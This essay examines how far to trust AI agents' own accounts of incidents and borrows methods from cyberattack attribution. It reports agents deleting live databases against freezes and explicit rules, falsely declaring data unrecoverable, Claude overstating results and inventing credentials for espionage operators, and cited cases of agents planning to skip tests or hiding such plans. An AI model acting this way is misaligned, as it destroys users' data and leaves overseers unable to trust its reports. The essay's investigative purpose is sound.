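# How far to trust an AI system's own reports about incidents involving it

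## What an AI system can know about an incident it took part in

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or send messages. An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, or nearly does. For example, an agent might delete a company's data, break into a network or give a customer false information. People investigating an incident often start by asking the system what happened, because it answers immediately and in plain language. A self-report is anything an AI system says, during or after an incident, about what it did, what state things are in, why it acted or who is responsible. Its value as evidence depends first on what information the system had when it produced the report.

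An exchange from July 2025 shows the difficulty. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code on request. On the ninth day he found that his live database was gone. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he asked the agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze" (a freeze is an order to change nothing). The agent confirmed that it had. 80 Level quotes more of its reply: "I saw empty database queries. I panicked and ran database commands without permission." The agent called this a catastrophic failure "on my part". It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production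 database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that he tried anyway and the restoration worked.

The agent's answers contain four kinds of claim. The first is about its actions. It said it ran the database commands, which a log kept by the database could confirm or refute. The second is about the state of the system. It said the data could not be restored, which anyone can test by trying to restore it. The third, "I panicked", explains why the agent acted, and a log would not record that. The fourth, "on my part", assigns responsibility, which depends at least as much on who gave the agent access to live data and who was supposed to enforce the freeze as on the commands themselves. The agent was right about the deletion and wrong about the restoration in the same conversation, so its account can't usefully be judged reliable or unreliable as a whole.

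### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a model to take actions. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffolding, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with their descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are numbers standing for pieces of text. It then produces new tokens that form either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command.

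The harness, not the model, runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of another tool call, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". That message ends the turn whether or not the file exists.

A transcript is the stored record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, results and sometimes the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the world outside the conversation. A booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A transcript can also leave out what happened around the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the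 example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding did not show it all the error messages. Investigators therefore value an outside record, which is kept by a system beyond the agent's reach, such as a cloud provider's audit log.

Many models also write out reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Users often cannot read it, though it seems the obvious place to find out why an agent did something. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how providers hold back the raw reasoning and send the application only an encrypted copy, which the application returns unread on the next turn. Bolin's sample reasoning record has a short readable summary next to a block of encrypted content. A company could therefore save all the data its agent exchanged with the provider and still be unable to read the reasoning behind a deletion.

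Ezell and colleagues warn that readable reasoning is not always faithful, meaning that the stated explanation may not match the process that produced the behaviour. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a structured log of agents' reasons, but acknowledges that the agent fills in the log itself, so a neat entry may be a rationalisation after the fact. The paper suggests comparing stated intentions with actions as a partial test. For example, if an agent logs that it will rule out a fault in DNS, the internet's address system, a reviewer can see whether it then ran any DNS checks.

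### What the model has to go on when questioned

In a loop like Codex's, the harness adds a question about an incident to the end of the history and sends the whole history to the model again. The model answers from that history. Bolin notes that Codex keeps its requests stateless, so each one has to include everything the model will need. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens this text, the context, to a "working memory". The model has no separate record of how it chose the damaging command.

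In an unbroken session, a model's answer about an earlier action can draw on internal states that resemble those behind the action, as well as on the text. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, providers save money by reusing the cached intermediate computation for that text. Without a cache, processing the text again recreates much the same computation. Models have no record of these states to consult, and whether they can report them accurately has to be tested by experiment.

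Starting a new session removes even the text of the earlier one. The agent then has only its instructions, its tools, and whatever the user pastes in or it can find on disk. If the user asks why it deleted a table, it has to infer the reason from that material, as a stranger would, although it will probably answer in the first person. The same problem can arise in the middle of a conversation. Bolin mentions that users can switch to a different model partway through. The new model then inherits a history of another model's actions and can explain them as its own.

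Long runs lose text too. A context window has a maximum size, up to a million tokens on Anthropic's current models, and agents that approach the limit compact the conversation. Codex, for example, replaces the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Anthropic also lets developers clear old tool results, which can leave the model with a record that it ran a command but not of what the command returned. Systems also differ in whether they keep earlier reasoning. Newer Claude models keep it in the context by default, while older ones drop it. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes reasoning tokens as discarded between steps, yet Codex passes earlier reasoning back in encrypted form. An investigator has to find out whether the model still had its earlier reasoning before giving any weight to its explanation of why it acted.

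InfoQ (2026) reports that on March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a faulty change to Claude Code, its coding agent. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn until a fix on April 10. Anthropic wrote that Claude went on working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. A user who asked such a session to explain an earlier step could still have received a fluent explanation, because the session still contained the commands and lacked only the reasons for them.

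Answers also vary by chance. A model picks each token partly at random from the likeliest candidates, so the same question about the same transcript can produce different accounts. If ten answers conflict, some of them are wrong, but even ten matching answers may share a mistake because they all rest on the same text.

The wording of the question matters at least as much, an effect called elicitation. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without authorisation and then sought administrator rights, which the system refused. Unprompted, the agent reported a technical failure caused by a missing dependency. In a later structured debrief, it described the same events as a policy breach. The paper recommends structured questioning on this basis, and the debrief does seem to have brought out more. But this is one incident, and a debrief organised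 around authorisation will tend to get answers about authorisation. The two accounts show how much the question can change the answer, but records of the incident are needed to determine which was right.

### Four ways a report can be false

If an agent reports that the tests passed when they did not, rerunning them will show that the report was false. Fixing the problem also requires knowing how the false report came about, which rerunning the tests does not show.

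The agent may have made an honest error. For example, the test program may have printed "success" after skipping half the tests, or the harness may have cut off the output before the failures appeared, so the report matched what the agent saw. Investigators can check for this by comparing the tool result in the transcript with what the tool actually did.

The report may also be a confabulation, a plausible account produced without access to the facts and without intent to deceive. Perhaps the agent never ran the tests, or compaction removed the result, and the model filled the gap with what usually happens at that point in a job. An investigator can check for this by looking for any basis for the claim in the model's context. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) offers some evidence of this tendency. It compared agents' plans and closing reports with the record of their actions.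 The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report drifted towards that plan.

Sycophancy, or agreement with the questioner, needs a separate test. If the user wrote "so everything passes now, right?", the system's answer may reflect the question more than the test results. Training can encourage this. Ezell and colleagues point to an OpenAI update of April 2025 that made GPT-4o overly flattering, which the company tentatively traced to changes in how it used feedback and other data. To check for sycophancy, an investigator can ask neutrally in a fresh copy of the conversation, then ask with the opposite slant, and see whether the answer changes. Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so the agent's confession to all three would have been stronger evidence if he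 had asked only "what happened to the database?"

The remaining possibility is deception, in which the failed result was in the context and the model registered it, but the report stated the opposite in a way that served some end, such as getting the work accepted. Evidence of deception has to come from a mismatch between the report and what the model had processed, so investigators look for the failure in the tool results and for signs in the reasoning that the model registered it. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought set out a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests. They also cite the finding that penalising such thoughts in training can lead models to hide the behaviour, so the absence of a plan in the reasoning is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems.

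The published messages do not show which of the four explanations is right for the Replit agent's false statement about restoring the data. Lemkin called the agent a liar over other matters, including its reports on a unit test, but an agent with no information about how Replit's backups worked could have made the same statement about restoring the data.

### How much a statement should change one's mind

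Knowing that a report can be false is little help without some idea of how often such reports are false. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence, such as a report, supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

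If a model reports "the tests passed" 99% of the time when they did and 30% of the time when they did not, the report is 3.3 times as likely after a pass as after a failure (0.99 / 0.30). Someone who thought a pass and a failure equally likely should now put the odds of a pass at 3.3 to 1, or a probability of about 77%. Someone who gave a pass only a 10% chance should move to about 27%. The report is evidence that the tests passed, but not nearly enough to justify skipping them.

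An admission of failure from the same model is much stronger evidence than a claim of success. If the model always reports either a pass or a failure, it reports "the tests failed" 70% of the time when they failed and 1% of the time when they passed, so that report is 70 times as likely when the tests failed. The admission is strong evidence only while false confessions are rare. If an angry, leading question raised the two figures to 90% and 20%, the ratio would drop to 4.5. Asking again doesn't multiply the odds by the same factor each time, because a second answer drawn from the same context tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

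Those rates are invented, and measured ones are scarce. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examined 739 trials in which an agent had damaged a database. In 123 of them the agent produced no report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. An automatic scorer flagged 49 of the 616 written reports as missing or denying the damage, but 23 of those proved accurate when read. That leaves at least 26 bad reports, or 4.2%. The study's figures cover only trials with damage. If we guess that agents that did no damage would give a clean report 99% of the time, a clean report would multiply the odds of no damage by at most about 24. This is much better than 3.3, but it applies to one sort of claim in one set of tasks. It doesn't carry over to "I panicked", because there is no database to inspect and so no easy way to count how often that claim is false.

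### Words for errors, and who gets the blame

This arithmetic applies least well to claims about responsibility, because they are partly judgements about what people ought to have done. The words people use to describe an AI system's errors can bias those judgements early. The Register, in its headline, described Replit's service as telling "fibs galore". The computer scientist James Hendler, speaking to Communications of the ACM, objected that an AI system "has no desires or intentions" beyond those people give it.

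The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who tries to lead others away from the truth, from the bullshitter, who is indifferent to it. Bergstrom and Ogbunu preferred Frankfurt's term to "hallucination" in *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023). They attributed the intent to the people who design a system to impress or persuade without taking care that it is accurate. Slater, Humphries and Hicks argued in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (Scientific American) that treating the program as an agent can shift blame away from those who use it or program it.

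Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They argue that attributing the intent to the designers changes the subject from the mistake to the attitudes of the people behind the product. They suspect that "hallucination" suits companies because it hides a weakness in their products, and they prefer "inaccurate" or "wrong". Their objection to "confabulation" is strong when the word suggests a mind with a damaged memory, but weaker when it means that the facts were not in the context, which someone can check.

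In the Replit case, the word that most shaped blame was "panicked", which came from the agent and suggests a culprit that lost its nerve. But the repairs announced by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, concerned what the company had let the agent reach and how a customer could recover afterwards. They were separate databases for development and live use, a mode in which the agent can plan without touching code, and better backups. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz observe that chatbots routinely produce text in the form of an apology, but doubt that they are the kind of agent that can make one. An apology ordinarily involves someone taking responsibility. If Magnus and colleagues are right, the responsibility stayed with the people who already had it, even though the agent wrote "on my part".

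## Standards and failures in attributing cyberattacks

Attribution is the judgement of who or what caused an incident. Investigators of computer intrusions have practised it for decades, usually without a witness they could trust. Attackers hide, impersonate others, and sometimes plant false flags, which are pieces of evidence meant to make investigators blame another party. Later evidence has overturned some of the investigators' conclusions, and they have learned from experience which clues to believe.

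### From the machine to the responsible party

Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, imagines an office worker called Bill who finds that a spreadsheet has vanished from his computer. Network records show that a command from his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before. Susan says she did nothing to the file. She may be lying or have forgotten, or someone may have tricked her into deleting it or posed as her. The records identify the computer but don't show which of these explanations is true.

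Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party that bears ultimate responsibility. His main example is an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken over her computer. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but they did not talk about hacking.

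Investigators can trace the attack to Karen only if they have her computer's internet address and her provider's record of who was using that address at the time, which the provider may no longer have. They need access to her computer to trace it further, to George. Even a perfect trace would lead only to a computer in Greece, and no log on any of these machines would show whether the dinner conversation amounted to a request. How far investigators have to go depends on what they want to do. Someone who only wants to block the traffic can stop at the machine, while sanctions against Russia would depend on whether the conversation was a request.

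Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the work in a similar way. Technical staff find out how the intruders got in, operational analysts work out the kind of attack and attacker, and senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow along the way, because forensic traces can show the method of entry, but analysts have to form hypotheses about the motive. International law adds a further step, legal attribution, which makes a state answerable for an act. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) separates this step from technical and political attribution. Banks (2019), in *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, thinks that advanced states no longer have much trouble finding the machines used in an attack, but that legal responsibility remains hard to establish.

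The same levels exist in the Replit incident, where the agent's reply to Lemkin moved from describing the commands to assigning blame within a few sentences and sounded equally sure of both.

### Clues, confidence and rival explanations

The US Director of National Intelligence published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises its method. Investigators examine the attackers' techniques, malware, and infrastructure, such as the servers that sent commands to infected machines. They also consider the attackers' likely intent and outside sources such as security companies' reports.

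Even a very specific clue can be weak evidence if a culprit could easily fake it. Rid and Buchanan describe how the security company CrowdStrike attributed one campaign to Russia because the attackers had compiled most of their software during Russian working hours. According to a 2014 US indictment, five Chinese army officers switched off their command servers' check-ins at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. But timing patterns can be faked, since anyone can change a computer's clock. Language clues are not much more reliable. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang in an espionage program called Careto, but a careful forger could have put it there.

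Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, left clues that were much harder to fake. Its makers needed technical details of the plant's centrifuges and the drives that controlled their speed, and probably centrifuges of the same type to test it on. Few governments could have managed that. Duqu, a program discovered later, contained some of the same key modules. Because Stuxnet's source code wasn't widely available, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both.

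Clues from outside the damaged system are also harder for an intruder to control. When spies broke into US government networks in the late 1990s, in a campaign called Moonlight Maze, investigators began with the digital traces, then turned to intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, to see whether new communications equipment had appeared. Rid and Buchanan call this breadth of sources "aperture" and argue that it matters more as the question moves from the machine to the responsible party. An agent's transcript has a narrow aperture. It may record the commands in detail but contain nothing about who decided to let the agent run them.

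The Guide asks investigators to state how confident they are in their conclusion. The Congressional Research Service describes three levels. High confidence means that investigators believe the attribution beyond a reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to a particular actor but has significant gaps.

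The wording comes from the courts and can mislead. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* points out that intelligence assessments do not follow the standard of proof used in judicial proceedings. Under US intelligence rules, analysts must also separate the probability of a judgement from their confidence in it, and should not combine the two in one sentence. An analyst might think it very likely that a certain group was responsible, yet have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on one informant. Officials do not always follow these rules. The Guide has no "100 percent" confidence level, but Rob Joyce, then the National Security Agency's cybersecurity director, described White House attributions that way, according to SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*.

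The Congressional Research Service also ranks attributions by their source. A guilty verdict comes first, then an indictment, then an official's statement. Security companies rank below governments, and news stories citing unnamed officials rank below the companies. "Conjecture" comes last and includes victims' claims about who attacked them and claims on social media. An attacker's own boast would presumably go there too. The ranking reflects authority more than evidence, since an official's brief statement ranks above a company's report with malware samples that other researchers can examine.

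To avoid settling on the first plausible culprit, analysts write down several explanations and look for evidence against each. Qintel's *From Chatter to Chain of Custody* suggests starting with three: the group that the clues point to did it, a copycat did it, or someone planted the clues. Analysts then count the evidence inconsistent with each. A clue that all three explanations predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change their assessment, however striking it is. Rid and Buchanan warn about bias, using an imagined case in which Saudi investigators establish that local Shia activists carried out an attack and then assume, without evidence, that Iran ordered it. For high-stakes cases, they suggest having a separate team repeat the whole analysis.

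### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Commentators soon named several suspects, and Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* mentions attributions to Russia, China and North Korea. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* found that similarities with other malware provided many leads but didn't establish who was responsible, and suggested that someone might have combined them on purpose.

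The best lead pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, explains how its analysts investigated that lead and why they rejected it. They had access to an infected server at a hotel near the Games. The malware's wiper, the component that erased files, overwrote them with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes. Malware from Bluenoroff, a part of Lazarus, did the same, but it also renamed each file before deleting it. Kaspersky considered the similarity weak evidence of a link, because two programmers could easily write similar routines.

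Then the analysts found a much better match. The Olympic Destroyer wiper had exactly the same Rich header as a Bluenoroff sample. The Rich header is an undocumented block of data that Microsoft's linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one file, adds near the start of a Windows program. It lists the tools used to build the program, their version numbers and how many items each one produced. The identical headers suggested that the same people had built both programs in the same environment.

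The analysts next checked whether the header matched the rest of the file and found that someone had copied it from the Bluenoroff file. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools, but the wiper referred to a Windows library, mscoree.dll, that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. The wiper's startup code was also of a kind that only the 2010 version produced. When Kaspersky built an almost identical program with the 2010 tools, the header was completely different and listed 99 imported functions, compared with 77 in the wiper's header.

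A second sample supported this. Someone in France had uploaded another version of the wiper to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. If its timestamp is genuine, this version was created less than two hours after the attack on the hotels. It did not have the hour's delay before shutting down the computer, and its Rich header appeared genuine. Kaspersky's explanation is that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the forged header.

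The matching header could not show whether Lazarus had built the wiper or someone had framed Lazarus, because an observer would expect it in either case. The mismatch between the header and the code pointed to framing, since Lazarus had no obvious reason to paste an old header of its own into a new program. Lazarus could still have planted a clumsy forgery to clear itself, and showing that the header was forged did not identify the real attackers. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* did not name them, but noted that they had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before.

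In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. Researchers usually call their unit Sandworm and associate Sofacy with a different GRU unit. If the charges are right, the attackers' habit of renting from certain hosting companies had led to the right agency, although an exact match in the malware file had led to the wrong country. The indictment is only an accusation, but without it the hosting evidence would have convinced few people.

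Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) raised the worry that forgeries like this could undermine confidence in everything security researchers report. Kaspersky's way of finding the forgery helps with that worry because it did not depend on trusting anyone. Other researchers could open the same file and compare the header's description with the code. An investigator can check an AI agent's summary of its own work in the same way, by comparing it with the work itself.

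### A false confession and a secret case

On April 8, 2015, attackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, took over its website and social media accounts, and posted jihadist messages in the name of the "CyberCaliphate". The claim was easy to believe because jihadists had murdered staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier. But by June, the security company FireEye had linked the CyberCaliphate's website to internet infrastructure used by APT28, also called Sofacy. In April 2025, the French government publicly blamed the GRU for the sabotage.

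The CyberCaliphate messages were evidence only that the attackers controlled the broadcaster's accounts. Whoever wrote them had no reputation to lose if they proved false. Admissions are usually credible because they harm the person who makes them, but this one did the attackers no harm and helped them if the police went looking for jihadists. Investigators learned more by finding out where the group hosted its website.

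The November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures led to the opposite problem, an accusation that may well have been right but that outsiders could not check. The attackers wiped computers and published internal emails when Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On December 19 the FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities to earlier malware and overlaps in internet infrastructure, but said it could not share everything without exposing its sources and methods. Many security specialists were unconvinced, and some suspected a former employee. The Japan Times' *The Sony hacking scandal and the blame game* (2015) drew on Rid and Buchanan to warn that traces of a language or time zone in the code could be planted to mislead investigators.

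Lin mentions that the United States had reportedly placed monitoring tools in advance on networks that North Korea might use for attacks, and that these tools had recorded relevant activity. The recordings seem to have been the missing evidence, but publishing them would have shown North Korea where to look for the tools. In September 2018 the Justice Department unsealed charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with an affidavit of more than 170 pages that traced email and social media accounts connecting the Sony attack to other operations, including the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

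The sceptics of 2014 had a reasonable case, even if the FBI was right. Officials who had seen the recordings could have high confidence, but everyone else had only the FBI's word, plus some code and addresses that other attackers could have copied or reused. To judge how much weight to give the FBI's word, outsiders needed to know how often its attributions were wrong, and they didn't have the data to work that out.

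### How much evidence an accuser should show

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that accusations against states over cyberattacks should be substantiated. According to CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, all UN members accepted the group's norms in 2021, but this has not been enough to change behaviour. The norm on substantiation does not specify how much evidence is enough or who should see it. International law sets no specific threshold for attributing a cyberattack to a state and does not require states to publish their evidence.

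Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, proposes that a state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack should have to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. She notes that the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands oppose legal standards for public attribution because they regard it as a political decision. She agrees that a government may choose to say nothing about an attack, but argues that it should support any accusation it makes. Third parties also act on these accusations. After the United States and its allies attributed the NotPetya attack to the Russian military, insurers refused to pay companies that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war.

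A government can publish technical details of a cyberattack without showing who was responsible. After Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee's computers in 2016, the US government first accused Russia in October. In December the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a report with malware samples and details of the hackers' methods. Banks (2017) comments in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* that the report still offered little forensic evidence to confirm the October statement. A malware sample helps other organisations detect an intruder, but it identifies the intruder's employer only if other evidence links the malware to that employer.

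Some proposals would have an independent body attribute attacks. *Stateless Attribution* (2017), from the American research institute RAND, argued for an international group of experts without governments as members. A response on the Internet Governance Project's website agreed that governments should stay out, noted that Microsoft had revised its own proposal in that direction, and added that such an organisation would need immunity. But governments have access to the most evidence. A body without access to intercepted communications might have been unable to attribute the Sony attack for as long as everyone else was.

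In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr argues that a new body should supplement the existing mix of governments, companies and research groups rather than replace it. She observes that attributions from outside government are often faster and more detailed, and that a central institution would take a long time to set up. Having several attributors also makes her cross-checking test practical, because they can check one another's findings. Governments that distrust each other are also unlikely to agree on a single body. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), in a joint US-Chinese volume, describe the two countries' differences over public attribution as a growing strain on their relations.

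Officials usually respond to demands for evidence by saying that disclosure compromises sources. They are right that attackers read public reports about them. Rid and Buchanan recount that Careto's operators dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's publication. When the company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after exposure. An agency secretly monitoring such a group would have lost track of it, at least for a while.

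But Rid and Buchanan argue that openness makes an accusation more credible, lets other researchers improve it, and helps defenders protect themselves. Going public can produce new evidence, as when Duqu's operators rushed to clean up after researchers exposed them and left deleted files that investigators could recover. An accuser can also disclose selectively. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers named victims and gave the timing of thefts but contained few forensic details, fewer than Mandiant had already published about the same unit. The case for secrecy to protect sources is strongest for a hidden sensor like the one in the Sony case and much weaker for addresses the attackers already know someone has found.

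### Anthropic's attribution of an AI-run campaign

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the AI company Anthropic attributed a spying operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, and claimed high confidence. The attackers had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved important steps.

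Anthropic could see what the attackers' accounts had asked for and which commands the model had requested, because its service received the prompts and produced the replies. Linking those accounts to the Chinese state requires different evidence, such as connections to known servers, payment details or a choice of targets that suits one government. The report gave the conclusion in much more detail than the grounds for it.

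Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise. These are traces that defenders can search for on their own networks, such as internet addresses, domain names and hashes, which are short codes that identify exact copies of a file. Without them, a network administrator could not check for the same intruders, and another security company could not compare GTG-1002 with groups it already tracked. The attribution therefore fails Eichensehr's test, although she wrote it for states. The attribution also went further than the Congressional Research Service considers normal for companies, which mostly attribute attacks to a group they track without naming a government.

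Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account in private. It also had a reason not to disclose how it detected the accounts, since that information could help future attackers avoid detection. Indicators might have done less to identify the group than the critics assumed, because the attackers relied mostly on common, openly available hacking tools. Rid and Buchanan note that when everyone uses the same code, finding it in an attack is weak evidence of who was responsible. Server addresses would have been more useful, and the case for withholding them is weaker, because Anthropic had already banned the accounts and announced the discovery.

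In the passage most relevant to judging self-reports, Anthropic wrote that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers operating it and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

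An investigator who took those messages at face value would have recorded thefts that never happened. Nobody was accusing Claude of anything at the time, so pressure from a hostile questioner cannot explain the errors. Planned deception on the operators' behalf is also unlikely, because the overstatements did not help them. Confabulation could explain the errors, and so could a tendency to give users the good news they wanted. Anthropic said "often" but gave no count of true and false claims, so there is not enough information to calculate a likelihood ratio.

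Claude would also have been an unreliable source on who was responsible. The attackers had told it that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. If a victim had been able to ask Claude who it was working for, a sincere answer would have repeated this cover story. Like Susan in Lin's example, it could have carried out the action and still been wrong about its purpose.

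### Where AI incidents differ from cyberattacks

Lin notes that attribution, in the traditional sense, usually begins after investigators have decided that an incident involved foul play. If a programming mistake or bad input made a computer misbehave, they fix the problem without looking for a culprit. Many AI incidents do not fit clearly into either category. In the Replit case, nobody had set out to destroy the database, but the question of who was responsible remained. An investigator who insists on finding an attacker in such a case will either wrongly identify one or give up before establishing responsibility.

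The absence of an attacker also changes how to interpret a contradiction. Kaspersky could infer intent from the Rich header because someone had to copy it from one program to another. A language model can confabulate, so a conflict between an agent's account and the log is good evidence that the account is wrong, but much weaker evidence that anyone meant to mislead.

Cyber investigators seldom have to decide whether to believe the suspect, since the suspect is usually absent. After an AI incident, the system that ran the commands is both suspect and witness. Often it has also written the notes and commit messages (short descriptions that accompany changes to code) that an investigator would want to check its answer against. If these all agree, the investigator may still have only one source, just as a shared clock setting and a shared header in the Olympic Destroyer malware would both have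 come from the same forger.

The government that withheld evidence in the Sony case was investigating someone else's attack, whereas an AI developer may hold the prompts, the hidden reasoning and the model while investigating its own product. The developer can have good reasons not to publish them, including its customers' privacy, but the public then has to take the word of a party to the dispute. Eichensehr's preference for several attributors is useful here if someone other than the developer has records, as several parties did after an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

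Investigators of AI incidents do have one advantage over Lin's investigators, who could never put George back at his keyboard in Greece, with the same memories and instructions, to see whether he would attack again. If the developer still has the version of the model involved and lets investigators use it, they can come close to this by running it repeatedly from a saved copy of the same context.

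## What deployed systems said, compared with the records

Nobody has published a rerun of that kind for the incidents below. Investigators and reporters had an agent's statement and sometimes something to check it against, such as a restored database, a deletion log or a full command history. The agents mostly described their own actions correctly. Their clearest errors were about the state of the system, such as declaring data lost that somebody later recovered. Their explanations and admissions of guilt got most of the attention, but hardly anyone tested them.

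### "Impossible" and "irreversible"

The Replit agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which mattered more to him than the confession that made headlines in July 2025. By the count on his own site, SaaStr, he had lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The Stack wrote that he seemed to believe the agent. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, described a feature that returned an app to an earlier checkpoint and undid "any database changes". Lemkin could have refuted the agent by reading the guide or trying the feature, and he eventually tried it. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says the false statement delayed recovery, though the dates of Lemkin's posts suggest a delay of about a day at most.

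The answer about recovery may have been an honest mistake, because the guide described the rollback as applying to the development environment, and Lemkin's data was live. Replit had only just started separating the two, according to a reply by Masad reproduced in LatestLY. Replit's *Data recovery* page now gives a different method for each. An answer about recovery could therefore go out of date when the product changed.

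The guide also said that a rollback undoes the "AI conversation context". Restoring a database this way may therefore erase the text the agent would need to answer questions about the deletion, so an investigator should copy the transcript first.

Reports conflict on whether the data was recovered. Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, quotes an article, based on an interview with Masad, that says Replit recovered the data. The AI Incident Database mentions "significant data loss". These accounts may describe different moments, but none says how many records existed after the restoration. SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. That is a claim about intent, and the agent had admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked.

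In April 2026 another agent made a similar mistake about recovery in a much more famous confession. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, posted his account under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it, using one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Crane then asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken.

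Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, quotes the agent calling the deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with helping to restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, although ChatAI expected a full reconstruction to take weeks.

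The agent may never have assessed whether this deletion could be undone. It probably took the word "irreversible" from its instructions, since Mallett describes one of the rules it broke as a ban on "destructive" or "irreversible" actions without permission. The word described a class of action, but readers took it as a finding about PocketOS's data.

The list of broken rules is the easiest part of the confession to believe and the least informative. The agent had the rules and its own commands in its context, and anyone else with both texts could compare them. The agent said it had acted alone "to 'fix' the credential mismatch", a problem it had run into with login details. That fits the sequence of events, but Crane's account includes no separate evidence of the reason, such as the agent's reasoning at the time.

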